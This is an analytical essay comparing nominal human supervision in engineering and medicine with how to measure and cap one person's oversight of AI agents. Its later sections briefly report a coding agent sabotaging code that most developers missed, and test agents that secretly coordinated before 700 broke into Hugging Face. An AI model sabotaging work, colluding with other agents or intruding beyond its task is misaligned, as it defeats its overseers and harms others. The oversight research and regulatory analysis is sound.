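State boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool whose output the engineer must review for accuracy and completeness. It concludes that Texas needs no new rule and advises engineers not to use AI for projects outside their competence. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) likewise holds that AI can't replace a licensed engineer's professional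 judgment.

NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reports that the council adopted a position on AI at its annual meeting in August 2025. The position calls for independent checks of AI output and clear records of methods, data and assumptions, and it urges state boards to write their own guidelines. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the position to its licensees in January 2026. Its accompanying letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), notes that the state has not made the position law. In Canada, the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use" of AI and gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate uses.

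North Carolina's guidance is stricter than Texas's. The state board's guidelines on artificial intelligence (2025) require an engineer to oversee all the data that goes into the AI, review the work in progress and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Suppose an AI system compares 10,000 layouts for a roof and picks the lightest. An engineer might not be able to repeat the search, but could confirm by ordinary calculation that the chosen layout is strong enough. The guidelines don't make clear whether that calculation would satisfy them.

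Texas, North Carolina and NCEES set no limit on how much AI-assisted work one engineer may seal, but the required review takes time. If AI cuts the time to draft a design from 40 hours to one and a proper review still takes eight hours, an engineer who does nothing else can responsibly seal at most five designs in a 40-hour week, even if the software produces 40.

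## Supervision on paper only: plan stamping, absent medical directors and discipline

Nominal supervision is supervision that is documented but not carried out. It arises where one person can't lawfully work without another's signature. For many buildings, a drafter needs an engineer's seal to get a permit, and in many states a nurse practitioner (NP) needs a physician's signature on an agreement before treating patients. The signature is therefore worth money even without supervision. Permit offices and licensing boards can check for the signature, but they don't see the supervision.

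Suppose an NP pays a physician $500 a month for supervision that would take four hours to do properly, and the physician could earn $150 an hour doing other work. Proper supervision would leave the physician $100 a month worse off, while signing the agreement and doing nothing would bring in $500 a month, or $60,000 a year from ten such agreements. Conscientious physicians have to charge more, so an NP who looks for the lowest price is likely to find one who does little.

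### The market for collaborating physicians

Many states call a physician who signs such an agreement a collaborating physician. Martin and Alexander surveyed 8,701 advanced practice nurses, most of them NPs, in late 2017 for *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*. Of those who worked under an agreement, about one in five said they or their employer paid a physician for it. Nurses who paid out of pocket to maintain an agreement paid a median of $500 a month, with a range of $4 to $4,167.

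About a third of the nurses whose physician worked outside their facility reported a fee, compared with 13% of those who shared an office with the physician. A physician in the same practice already profits from the nurse's work, while an outside physician may have no reason to sign except the fee, so the difference doesn't show that distant physicians supervise less.

The survey suggests that many physicians supervise lightly but few are completely absent. Only 57% of the nurses said their physician reviewed patients' records, and half spoke with the physician in person at least once a month. But 94% had discussed at least one case with someone on the physician's team in the past month. Some states don't require record reviews, so a physician who does none isn't necessarily breaking a rule.

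Companies now match nurse practitioners (NPs) with physicians. According to *NP Collaborative Practice Agreements*, a page from the staffing company DirectShifts, these services typically guarantee a match within 14 days, and fees are highest in states that cap the number of NPs per physician and require the physician to be nearby. The claim about fees is plausible, because a cap limits how many signatures each physician can sell, but it comes from a seller. Independent evidence is scarce. Ritter (2019), in *Exploring Collaborative Practice Agreements Between Nurse Practitioners And Physicians*, called the terms and costs of these agreements "poorly understood".

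### Engineers who seal other people's plans

Hawaii's licensing board for engineers and architects defines plan stamping as sealing a document that the licensee neither prepared nor supervised (*Notice Regarding "Plan Stamping" & Consumer Resources*, 2025). The board counts an engineer who substantially redoes someone else's plans as having supervised them.

Florida's case against the engineer Robert Kany shows how hard it can be to tell plan stamping from a lawful review. A draftsman without an engineering license contracted with homeowners to improve two houses, drew the plans and brought them to Kany. Kany discussed the projects with the draftsman, corrected the plans, checked them against the building code and sealed them. The state's engineering board revoked Kany's license in 2006, reasoning that an engineer in responsible charge must initiate the design.

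In *Kany v. Florida Engineers Management Corp* (2007), a Florida District Court of Appeal reversed the revocation. It found that the board's rule did not require the engineer to start the design. The rule let an engineer approve other people's decisions before anyone carried them out, and nobody builds from a draft. Kany had also known the draftsman for seven or eight years and trusted his work. The court said that boards may punish an engineer who takes a fee to seal plans without verifying them, but Kany had reviewed these plans.

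The hearing judge had recommended only a reprimand, because the plans for one house had so many structural deficiencies that Kany was negligent to seal them. Kany therefore had enough control to satisfy the rule but still reviewed those plans poorly. The seals on the two sets of plans looked the same, although one set had a single small deficiency and the other fell below minimum engineering standards.

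An engineer can also control the drawings but know too little about the building. In 2022, an engineer in California signed plans for solar panels on a Minnesota house, using only a contractor's photographs. The engineer's own firm drew the plans, so this wasn't plan stamping. The plans described a roof built with trusses when it had ordinary rafters, and they didn't show that anyone had checked whether it could hold the panels, according to the *Stipulation and Consent Order* of the Minnesota Board of Architecture, Engineering, Land Surveying, Landscape Architecture, Geoscience and Interior Design. The owner noticed wet insulation in the attic after the contractor drilled into the roof, and another engineer's investigation exposed the errors. The board imposed a $7,000 penalty and revoked the engineer's license, but suspended the revocation. California had separately put the engineer on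 probation for incompetence and for aiding an unlicensed engineer.

Some engineers offer to sell their stamp. The California Architects Board's *Enforcement Actions* describes a $2,000 fine for a civil engineer who offered in writing to provide "a professional stamp" for building permits. The board cited the engineer under the law on what structural engineers may do without an architect's license, so the case doesn't show that the plans went unchecked.

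Other people use engineers' seals without involving the engineer at all. In a notice headed *ATTN*, Maryland's engineering board warned that sellers on the freelance websites Fiverr and Upwork had misused engineers' seals. In one case, the board traced the misuse of three engineers' seals to someone in Bangladesh. Many of these cases are discovered when a property owner or building official tries to contact the engineer. Florida's engineering board alleges that a man used his dead father's seal hundreds of times starting in 2018, according to ENR's *Florida Board*.

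### Medical directors who were seldom there

A medical spa sells treatments such as Botox injections, laser procedures and intravenous vitamins. Many of these legally count as medical care, so a physician usually has to take responsibility for them as medical director. The Oregon Medical Board's *Responsibilities of Medical Directors of Medical Spas* tells directors to regard the spa's patients as their own.

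Michael Gallagher, an anesthesiologist, was the medical director of Luxe Med Spa in Wortham, Texas. On July 10, 2023, the spa's owner, who had no medical license, gave a customer, Jenifer Cleveland, an IV infusion that included a prescription electrolyte solution. Cleveland became unresponsive and died. According to KCEN, the medical board alleged in its suspension order that the owner could order prescription solutions with Gallagher's credentials. The spa had no protocols for IV therapy, and no medically licensed staff were present when it gave infusions. Gallagher lived and worked more than 100 miles away, according to Freestone County Times' *Owner, Medical Director Arraigned in Luxe Med Spa Death*.

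The Texas Medical Board (2023) suspended Gallagher's license three months after the death. Its final order (summarized in Texas Medical Board, 2024) limited him to practicing anesthesia and barred him from supervising PAs and advanced practice nurses other than nurse anesthetists. When he directs several anesthesia cases at once, he must document all seven of Medicare's required tasks for each one, so the board can check specific tasks rather than a general duty to supervise.

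The Texas Medical Board (2026) suspended his license again in June after his arrest for criminally negligent homicide. In July, he and the owner pleaded not guilty to charges that include murder, and the court tentatively set the trial for October 2026. The autopsy report lists the manner of death as undetermined.

Other directors were also reportedly absent, though no deaths are known in their cases. *Licensing board levies $10,000 fine on medical director of Waukee spa* (Hanson, 2025) reports that Iowa's medical board fined the director of a spa near Des Moines in December 2025. The director was supposed to review the work of the spa's NPs but allegedly spent two or three days a week at a job 80 miles away. In California, the medical board accused a physician who owned a spa of being there only about three days a month. Two PAs were supposed to examine new patients, but the owner told investigators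 that they were never on site, according to AmSpa's *California Medical Board Recommends Disciplinary Action Against Bakersfield Spa Owner*. Investigators learned this only after authorities had searched the premises and taken medical records.

A physician may also lend their name to a whole chain of medical spas. According to the Texas board's summary, Jaime Schwartz, a Los Angeles physician, had a contract with a company that directly or indirectly controlled his practice at several medical spas across California. Nonphysicians owned the company. The Medical Board of California (2011) treats a physician who serves as medical director of such a business as aiding the unlicensed practice of medicine. California disciplined Schwartz on that ground, and Texas, where he also had a license, then ordered him to pass an exam and pay $2,500. The contract would have broken the same rule even if it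 had given the company control of only one spa.

At the same meeting, Texas imposed the same $2,500 penalty on a physician who had delegated work to a PA in Maryland without filing the agreement there. The summary mentions no failure to supervise that PA. A missing document is easy to prove, so boards can punish it even when the physician may have actually supervised the PA.

### How often boards find nominal supervision

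Nobody seems to have measured how common nominal supervision is, and boards' published statistics don't help much. The Texas board disciplined 22 physicians at that meeting in August 2024. Gallagher's case, Schwartz's and that of the physician with the unfiled agreement involved supervision or delegation. Gallagher's began in Texas, and the other two followed discipline elsewhere. The board sorts its orders under headings such as "quality of care" and "unprofessional conduct" but has no heading for supervision, so a reader has to find these cases one by one.

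Boards rarely take strong action for any offense. KCEN reported that the Texas board received 8,927 complaints in 2020 and issued 30 temporary suspensions. That is about one suspension for every 300 complaints. Florida's engineering board doesn't appear much stricter, as it revoked no licenses in the year to June 2025.

There are also no reliable figures on how many cases begin only after harm or a complaint. In the cases above where the records show how the problem was discovered, it emerged after someone had died, found water damage or tried to reach an engineer, and never through a routine check. These cases may not be typical, though, because serious cases get more publicity.

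If boards act only after harm occurs, supervising on paper can be profitable even for a physician who is eventually caught. Suppose a clinic pays a physician $500 a month as its nominal supervisor. It gives 2,000 treatments a year, and one in 10,000 causes harm serious enough for a complaint. The first complaint comes after five years on average, when the physician has collected $30,000. A $10,000 fine leaves $20,000. A physician who supervises ten such clinics faces the first complaint after six months on average, but has also collected $30,000 by then. Only a much larger fine or the loss of a license would make the arrangement unprofitable.

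### How supervisors can evade each safeguard

States have tried several ways to make supervision visible. Most of them produce another document that someone can fill in without supervising.

**Chart reviews.** Suppose a state requires physicians to review 10% of records, and a physician supervises ten nurse practitioners (NPs) who each see 20 patients a day. In a month of 21 working days, the physician must review 420 records. This takes 21 hours at three minutes each or 70 minutes at ten seconds each, and the signatures look the same either way. Software that records how long each file was open would expose the faster review, unless the physician leaves files open while doing something else. The NP may also pick the easiest cases, so the sample needs to be random. Even a careful reviewer sees only what the NP wrote down.

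These requirements also have drawbacks. Martin and Alexander found that nurses in states with mandatory record reviews had 40% higher odds of saying that their agreement restricted patients' care.

A physician can sign a log for a visit that never took place, so records that someone else keeps for another purpose are better evidence. In the Iowa case, for example, a work schedule from the director's second job could show which days the director was 80 miles away.

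Alabama charges $200 to register each agreement between a physician and a nurse practitioner, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *Fees Associated With Collaborative* practice rule. A register lets a board count a physician's agreements, which it must do to enforce a cap. But the agreements don't need renewal, and the board treats them as continuing until someone reports that they have ended, so a physician who stopped supervising years ago can still appear in the register as a supervisor.

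**Limits on sites and distance.** Limits such as Kansas's cap on PAs at separate locations prevent a physician from covering many distant clinics, but they don't stop a physician from neglecting one. A distance rule would have applied to Gallagher and the Iowa director, though a physician who works next door can also neglect a clinic. Nurses under distance rules also had 59% higher odds of reporting restricted care.

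Requiring a clinic to display its medical director's name lets patients and inspectors know whom to call, but the name may be false. When Iowa investigators asked a spa owner who her medical director was, she named a psychiatric nurse practitioner, who told the board that talks about the role "did not go beyond theoretical", News From The States reported. Maryland's forged seals also came to light through direct contact with the supposed engineer, so a board could catch some false names by calling everyone listed.

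An inspector who visited Luxe unannounced during an infusion would have found no licensed staff there. Inspections are less useful when the staff have licenses and only the supervisor is missing. A physician who comes three days a month would be absent on about 86% of working days, but that breaks no rule where the law allows supervision by telephone. The inspector would have to ask the physician about particular patients, much as Florida's board can question an engineer about a design. Hawaii's engineering board, for example, has no authority to investigate and relies on a separate state office that takes complaints.

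### Texas's law after the Luxe death

Texas responded to Cleveland's death with House Bill 3749, or Jenifer's Law, which took effect on September 1, 2025. The original bill, which covered medical spas in general, would have required a trained physician to direct each spa, conduct initial assessments and prepare treatment plans, according to Winston & Strawn's *Texas Bill Introduced to Regulate Medical Spas Now Focused on Elective IV Therapy*. It would also have required a physician to supervise on site, according to *Revised Texas House Bill 3749 Heads to Governor's Desk* from AmSpa, the spas' trade association.

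The final law covers only elective IV therapy outside physicians' offices and licensed health facilities. National Law Review's *Needle Little Regulation* (2025) explains that only physicians, PAs, advanced practice nurses and registered nurses may give it, and that physicians may no longer delegate it to unlicensed staff. The PAs and nurses must work under "adequate physician supervision", which doesn't require a physician on site. McGuireWoods notes that nothing changes for spas that offer no IV therapy.

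The law also applies the state's cap on how many PAs and NPs can prescribe under an agreement with one physician. A Senate committee's version of the bill, published by the Texas Legislature, counts IV therapy agreements toward that cap and removes the usual exceptions. This would stop one physician from signing for dozens of IV clinics. The cap would not have affected Luxe if it was Gallagher's only spa, and the board's orders mention no other.

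The ban on unlicensed staff is probably the most useful part, because an inspector can check a license in minutes and a nurse is more likely to recognize an emergency. But the board had already found Gallagher's conduct unlawful under the older rules. Luxe went unnoticed because nobody had looked, and a new ban doesn't change that unless the state also inspects.

### Three failures that need different remedies

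A supervisor may have too many people to supervise, no time set aside for supervising them, or no intention of doing it. Suppose a state caps PAs at four per physician. The table shows how the cap would affect three physicians.

| Failure | PAs before the cap | Weekly time for supervision | Time per PA before the cap | Time per PA after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people | 12 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
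| No time set aside | 3 | None, because of the physician's own patients | None | None |
| No intention to supervise | 1 | 2 hours in the agreement, none in practice | None | None |

The cap on physician assistants helps only physicians who had too many to supervise. Physicians whose other work leaves no time for supervision need a limit on that work. Medicare sets such a limit for anesthesiologists who direct cases, and accreditors set one for faculty who supervise residents in clinics. Employers have a reason to resist these limits because they have to pay for the hours reserved for supervision.

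Hours reserved for supervision would go unused if the physician never intended to supervise. A board needs evidence of what the physician did that doesn't come from the physician, and a penalty larger than the fees the physician collects. The people under supervision could provide some of that evidence, as residents do when they rate their anesthesiologists. But an NP who pays for a signature may also prefer to work unsupervised, and one who reports an absent physician risks losing the agreement and with it the right to work. Some nurses in Martin and Alexander's survey had needed more than six months to replace a physician. A state could make reporting safer by letting NPs continue to practice while they look for a new physician.

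A cap limits how much a nominal supervisor can earn. At $500 a month per agreement, a physician would earn $300,000 a year from fifty agreements but only $42,000 from seven. However, the other 43 NPs would still need signatures and could buy them from seven more physicians who supervise no better.

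## What to count when one person supervises AI agents

A cap on agents per supervisor would limit the supervisor's workload only if each agent added a similar amount of work. A physician assistant is one person no matter how a clinic arranges the schedule, but a company can split one AI agent into ten, or merge ten into one, with almost no effort.

### Why the agent is a poor unit

Suppose a law allows five agents per supervisor and a company has twenty. The company could merge them into five agents that each do four jobs, or keep one agent and have it start the other nineteen. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by Osmani, describes orchestrators that turn a backlog into continuous work, with a person stepping in only when something fails. If the law counts only the orchestrator, the cap has no effect. If it counts every sub-agent, one that spends thirty seconds searching a folder counts as much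 as one that issues refunds all day.

Agents also run for very different lengths of time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from a user's instruction to the agent's next stop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one user describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and an engineer at another company had started 2,425 sessions since December. Counting the agents running at one moment would reveal little about either person's workload. Counting full-time equivalents, as some states do for part-time PAs, wouldn't help much, because an agent that runs all night may need less attention than one that runs for ten minutes.

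Even one agent can produce text faster than a person can read it. *ParallelPilot* cites measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, roughly six to nine times an average adult's reading speed. A single task produces about 3,200 words, which would take more than 13 minutes to read. Supervisors must also verify the work, and *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that oversight is hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify. A cap would count every agent equally, but Zhu and Cai note that a coding agent with automatic tests and a record of its changes may be easier to verify than a stronger model that clicks through a live account.

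### The load formula

A supervisor's load is the time that the agents' work requires from a person. If agent *i* needs *r* reviews per hour and each takes *m* minutes, the load is

load = Σ (*rᵢ* × *mᵢ*) ÷ 60

The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all the agents. A load of 1 would take up every minute of the supervisor's time.

Ten agents that each need four three-minute reviews an hour require 120 minutes of attention per hour, a load of 2. If the supervisor may spend at most 70% of the time on reviews, 42 minutes an hour are available. Each agent needs 12 minutes, so the limit is three agents.

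If the ten agents were merged into one that made 40 requests an hour, the supervisor would still face 120 minutes of review per hour, but a cap on agents would count only one. Forty agents that each need one three-minute review every four hours require 30 minutes of review per hour, a quarter as much, yet a cap of three agents would forbid them. Likewise, a pharmacist's checking load depends more on the number of prescriptions than on the number of technicians.

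Limiting the supervisor's hours isn't enough if the agents keep producing work. If ten agents produce 120 minutes of review work every hour and the supervisor has 42 minutes to review it, the backlog grows by 78 minutes an hour. After an eight-hour day, more than ten hours of review are waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on the time an institution spends reviewing AI output and proves that this protects the reviewers however much work arrives. But the backlog stays bounded only if the institution accepts a smaller share of the work as demand grows. In the ten-agent example, it could accept 35%.

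Delays can become long well before the supervisor runs out of time. In a standard model of a queue with random arrivals, the average wait before a three-minute review is 3 × load ÷ (1 − load) minutes, where load is the share of the supervisor's time that reviews take up. With three agents, the load is 0.6 and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. With four, the load is 0.8 and the wait is 12 minutes. Real waits would be shorter if agents stopped making requests while they waited. The average may not show moments when several agents need the supervisor at once, which can also happen to an anesthesiologist covering four rooms.

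The value of *m* is harder to establish than the number of reviews, because people check less carefully when they are busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who weighs the harm from a missed error against the delay that checking causes for the rest of the queue. The reviewer skips drafts whose apparent risk is below a threshold, which rises with congestion. If the supervisor of ten agents spends only 30 seconds on each review, the measured load falls from 120 minutes to 20, which appears to be well within the limit. *m* should therefore be the time a careful review would take, which may be much longer than the time the supervisor spent.

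### What robot supervision adds

Robotics researchers have worked on the same problem for more than twenty years. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. A robot's neglect time is how long it can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore its performance.

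fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

An agent that needs a three-minute review every 15 minutes has a neglect time of 12 minutes, so the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. The load formula gives the same answer for identical agents if the supervisor can be busy 100% of the time.

The original formula is usually too optimistic. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress. Neglect times were much shorter in actual use, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has to decide which one needs help and remember what it was doing.

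Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding the time a vehicle waits for its operator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example also waits three minutes for the supervisor, the fan-out falls from five to three.

They tested the correction on 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The smallest cut was for a highly automated version in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. That version resembles an orchestrator that needs a person only when something fails. Only three people used each version,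 so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a supervisor with enough time can still miss the moment when an agent needs help.

The 70% ceiling also comes from this field. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The operators were controlling vehicles, so 70% is a reasonable starting point for AI agents but not an established limit.

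Robotics researchers still use fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to choose the number of drones for an experiment. Each drone needed its pilot's attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions took about five seconds and the rest took 38 to 51 seconds on average, which implies a limit of roughly nine to twelve drones. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of single robots that ten would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once.

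The number of machines can be a poor guide to the supervisor's workload. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that when one command directs many robots, the operator's effort grows more slowly than the number of robots. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, confirmed in three experiments that the older formulas overestimate capacity. Perkins also found that directing robots in groups allows larger teams but makes it harder to see and control each robot.

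Estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise range from two to twelve, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). In the paper's own experiment, 24 people watched three to nine simulated vehicles and passed any problems to a separate operator. They did best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to call for help when a vehicle didn't need it. They would presumably have managed fewer vehicles if they had also had to solve the problems.

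### People who run several coding agents

Studies of people who supervise several AI agents have so far measured speed and comfort more than missed errors. For *ParallelPilot*, Microsoft researchers interviewed 14 colleagues who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually had three sessions open. Individual maximums were generally between three and eight sessions, although one person described giving small, separate jobs to 20. A developer who ran five or six said they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

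The researchers then gave 16 developers two sets of six coding tasks, with 20 minutes for each set. The developers did one set with their usual kind of tools and the other with a system that planned the work, kept a log and showed which agents needed attention.

| | Usual tools | With the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |
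| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |

A better interface raised the number of agents people used by about 40%, so a legal limit based on one interface could soon be out of date. But the developers didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Neither set of tasks required them to review the code, so the experiment shows only how many agents they could keep busy. A 63% increase in finished tasks would mean 63% more work for anyone who had to check them.

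Reviews can fail even with a single agent. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code. A low cap on agents can give supervisors time to check, but these developers mostly missed the sabotage because they barely reviewed the code.

Most users still run few agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* used 30 days of automatic records from Claude Code and found that 84% of users never had more than two sessions active at the same time. Another 11.4% reached three, and 4.7% reached four or more. A cap of three agents would have affected about one in twenty of these users, although it would probably affect many more at companies that rely heavily on agents. Stack Overflow (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and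 other professionals, and 63% of the technologists said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

### Seven units compared

A good counting unit has to track the supervisor's load, leave records that an outsider can check, and be hard to manipulate.

| Unit | Tracks load | Can be audited | Resists evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running | Poorly | Only with the user's own records | No: merge agents or hide sub-agents |
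| Top-level tasks | Roughly | Yes, if software records who assigned them | Partly: combine tasks |
| Actions taken | Poorly, since most need no review | Yes | Partly: one script can do many things |
| Approvals requested | Only if people read them | Yes | No: turn them off or bundle them |
| Volume of output | Fairly well for reading | Yes | Partly: replace output with summaries |
| Reviewer minutes | Best | Only with standard times | Only with standard times |
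| Actions weighted by harm | Tracks danger better than time | Depends on who sets the weights | Partly: use a lenient scorer |

Top-level tasks, the jobs that a person assigns, are a better unit than agents because starting sub-agents doesn't change the count. But a user can assign "fix this bug" twenty times or "fix these twenty bugs" once, so a company could reduce its count just by writing longer instructions. Similarly, a Korean hospital could get a better grade just because the grading switched from counting beds to counting patients.

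The company that supplies the model can count actions more easily than agents. Anthropic analyzed 998,481 tool calls in its study of agent autonomy. But when customers build their own agents, Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it can count what these agents do but not how many there are. A regulator that wanted to count agents would have to rely on records kept by the businesses subject to the cap.

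The number of actions is a poor measure of a supervisor's load because agents are doing more between reviews. Anthropic (2025) found that the number of actions Claude Code took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. In the later study, average human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A limit on actions would have become stricter over this period even though each action needed less attention.

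Counting approvals would reward the loosest supervision, because sessions run without individual approvals would add nothing to the count. New users of Claude Code ran about 20% of sessions this way, and the most experienced users ran more than 40%. Yet experienced users still intervened, interrupting the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

An approval is also weak evidence that anyone read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test that included dangerous commands among the prompts. People caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the software vendor Hyrax, which cites Anthropic's data. They caught about 17% early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more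 prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, but the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they read a few large requests more carefully than many small ones.

Volume of output is a better measure of reading time, but developers already avoid reading most of it. Several developers in the *ParallelPilot* interviews relied on logs or summaries, and one reported reading these files and "not looking at code". A summary gives the supervisor less to read, but the same amount of work still needs checking.

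Reviewer minutes match the load formula directly, but software records time more easily than attention. Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, but doesn't separate time spent checking its work from time spent giving instructions or waiting. A law could avoid this problem by assigning a standard number of minutes to each kind of review.

Weighting actions by harm would focus attention on the dangerous ones. Anthropic had its model Claude score the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10. Adding up such scores doesn't show how busy a supervisor is, because ten harmless actions scored 1 would count as much as one very dangerous action scored 10. Harm is more useful for deciding which actions need review at all. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions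 an hour would take about four irreversible ones, which a person could check individually.

That percentage comes from one company's customers, and almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Claude also assigned the labels, often without knowing what happened afterward. Agents in finance or customer service may take irreversible actions far more often, and a series of reversible steps can still cause harm if nobody notices in time to undo them.

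### A draft counting clause

The most workable combination is to use harm to decide which actions need review and standard minutes to measure the load. A law could include a schedule, or official list, of actions such as payments, deletions and messages to customers, with a review time for each. The counting clause could read:

1. A supervisor must review each action in the schedule before it takes effect, whether or not the software asks for approval.
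2. Each review counts as the number of minutes in the schedule, however quickly the supervisor finishes it.
3. One supervisor's reviews may not add up to more than 42 minutes in any hour.
4. Whoever starts an agent must arrange these reviews for its actions and for those of every agent it starts, directly or through other agents.
5. One review may cover several actions only if they are identical in everything the supervisor has to check.

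The table applies this clause to the ten agents from the earlier example, assuming that each agent takes four scheduled actions an hour and that the schedule allows three minutes per action.

| Arrangement | Agents a person started | Approvals requested per hour | Minutes counted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate agents | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| All ten merged into one | 1 | 40 | 120 |
| One orchestrator with 40 sub-agents | 1 | 40 | 120 |
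| Ten agents with approvals turned off | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Four different actions in each approval | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| Supervisor approves each action in 15 seconds | 10 | 40 | 120 |

Splitting or merging agents changes their number but not the minutes needed to review their actions. One supervisor can approve at most 14 of these actions an hour, so the other 26 must wait or go to someone else. Three supervisors could review all 40 if they divided the actions evenly, even if a single agent produced them all. An inspector could find a violation by multiplying the actions in the log by their standard times, without knowing how closely anyone read them.

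The clause leaves out the time needed to follow many separate jobs. Forty sub-agents on unrelated projects are harder to track than one agent on one project, so the supervisor would have to use the 18 minutes left free each hour to switch between them and notice problems.

The result also depends heavily on the standard times. If the schedule allowed one minute instead of three, the same supervisor could approve 42 actions an hour. A regulator could set the times by planting known errors in realistic requests and measuring how long reviewers need to catch most of them. It would have to repeat the test as the agents and review software changed.

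Users could still try to split or merge the actions themselves. A script that pays 50 different invoices may be one tool call, but the fifth rule requires 50 reviews because the supervisor has to check each invoice. One newsletter to 50 customers needs only one review, because the text is the same for all of them. Splitting is harder to prevent if the schedule has a threshold. If it covers only payments above $1,000, an agent can avoid review by sending $1,200 as two payments of $600, unless the schedule adds up all payments to the same recipient over a longer period.

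## Whether a cap on agents per supervisor would work

Davenport suggests that one person can oversee perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants governments to outlaw large swarms (groups of agents that run at the same time). One of the essay's main examples is an OpenAI test with 1,200 agents that the company meant to work individually. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Wright (2026) reports in *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* that the break-in prompted calls for better regulation.

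With a cap of ten agents per supervisor, OpenAI would have needed 120 supervisors for that test. Each would have had nearly 600 messages and files to check, and none would have seen the whole exchange. The cap might still have prevented the break-in, mainly because OpenAI would probably have run a smaller test rather than assign 120 people to it.

A ban on large swarms would also have prevented one of the most impressive uses of agents so far. OpenAI used about 10,000 of them to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians can check a proof without having watched the agents write it, so 1,000 supervisors would have added little confidence in the result. But the supervisors might have noticed where the agents got their ideas. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed data from a researcher who was close to a solution.

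### What EU law requires of companies that use AI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems and sets no cap on agents per supervisor. Under a separate article, deployers (the organizations that use these systems) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

A regulator could argue that someone supervising fifty agents with no time to check them lacks the support the EU AI Act requires. The Act also requires oversight measures to match a system's risks and level of autonomy. But *Article 26* (activeMind.legal) leaves deployers free to organize their own resources for oversight, so a company could reply that staffing is its own decision.

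*Regulating AI Agents* points out a larger gap in the Act. Companies that build high-risk systems must design oversight into them or specify oversight measures for deployers, but the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out those measures. Many agents, such as those that write software or answer customers' emails, may also fall outside the high-risk category, because it depends mostly on what a system is for.

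These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

### Limits for driverless taxis and drones

Some rules for physical machines cap the number of machines per person. Guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rule for small drones lets a pilot fly only one at a time. The agency has waived this limit for light shows in which one person controls hundreds of drones.

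The waivers make sense because the drones in a light show follow a fixed program over an area that the organizers can keep clear of people. AI agents choose their own steps, so a large number of them is harder to predict. China's limit is stricter than one experiment would suggest. People in that experiment did best when watching five to seven simulated vehicles, but they passed any problems to a separate operator, whereas a remote safety operator may have to solve them.

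Vehicles are also much easier to count than agents. An inspector can compare a list of registered taxis with a list of operators on duty, and a company can't combine three taxis into one to satisfy the rule.

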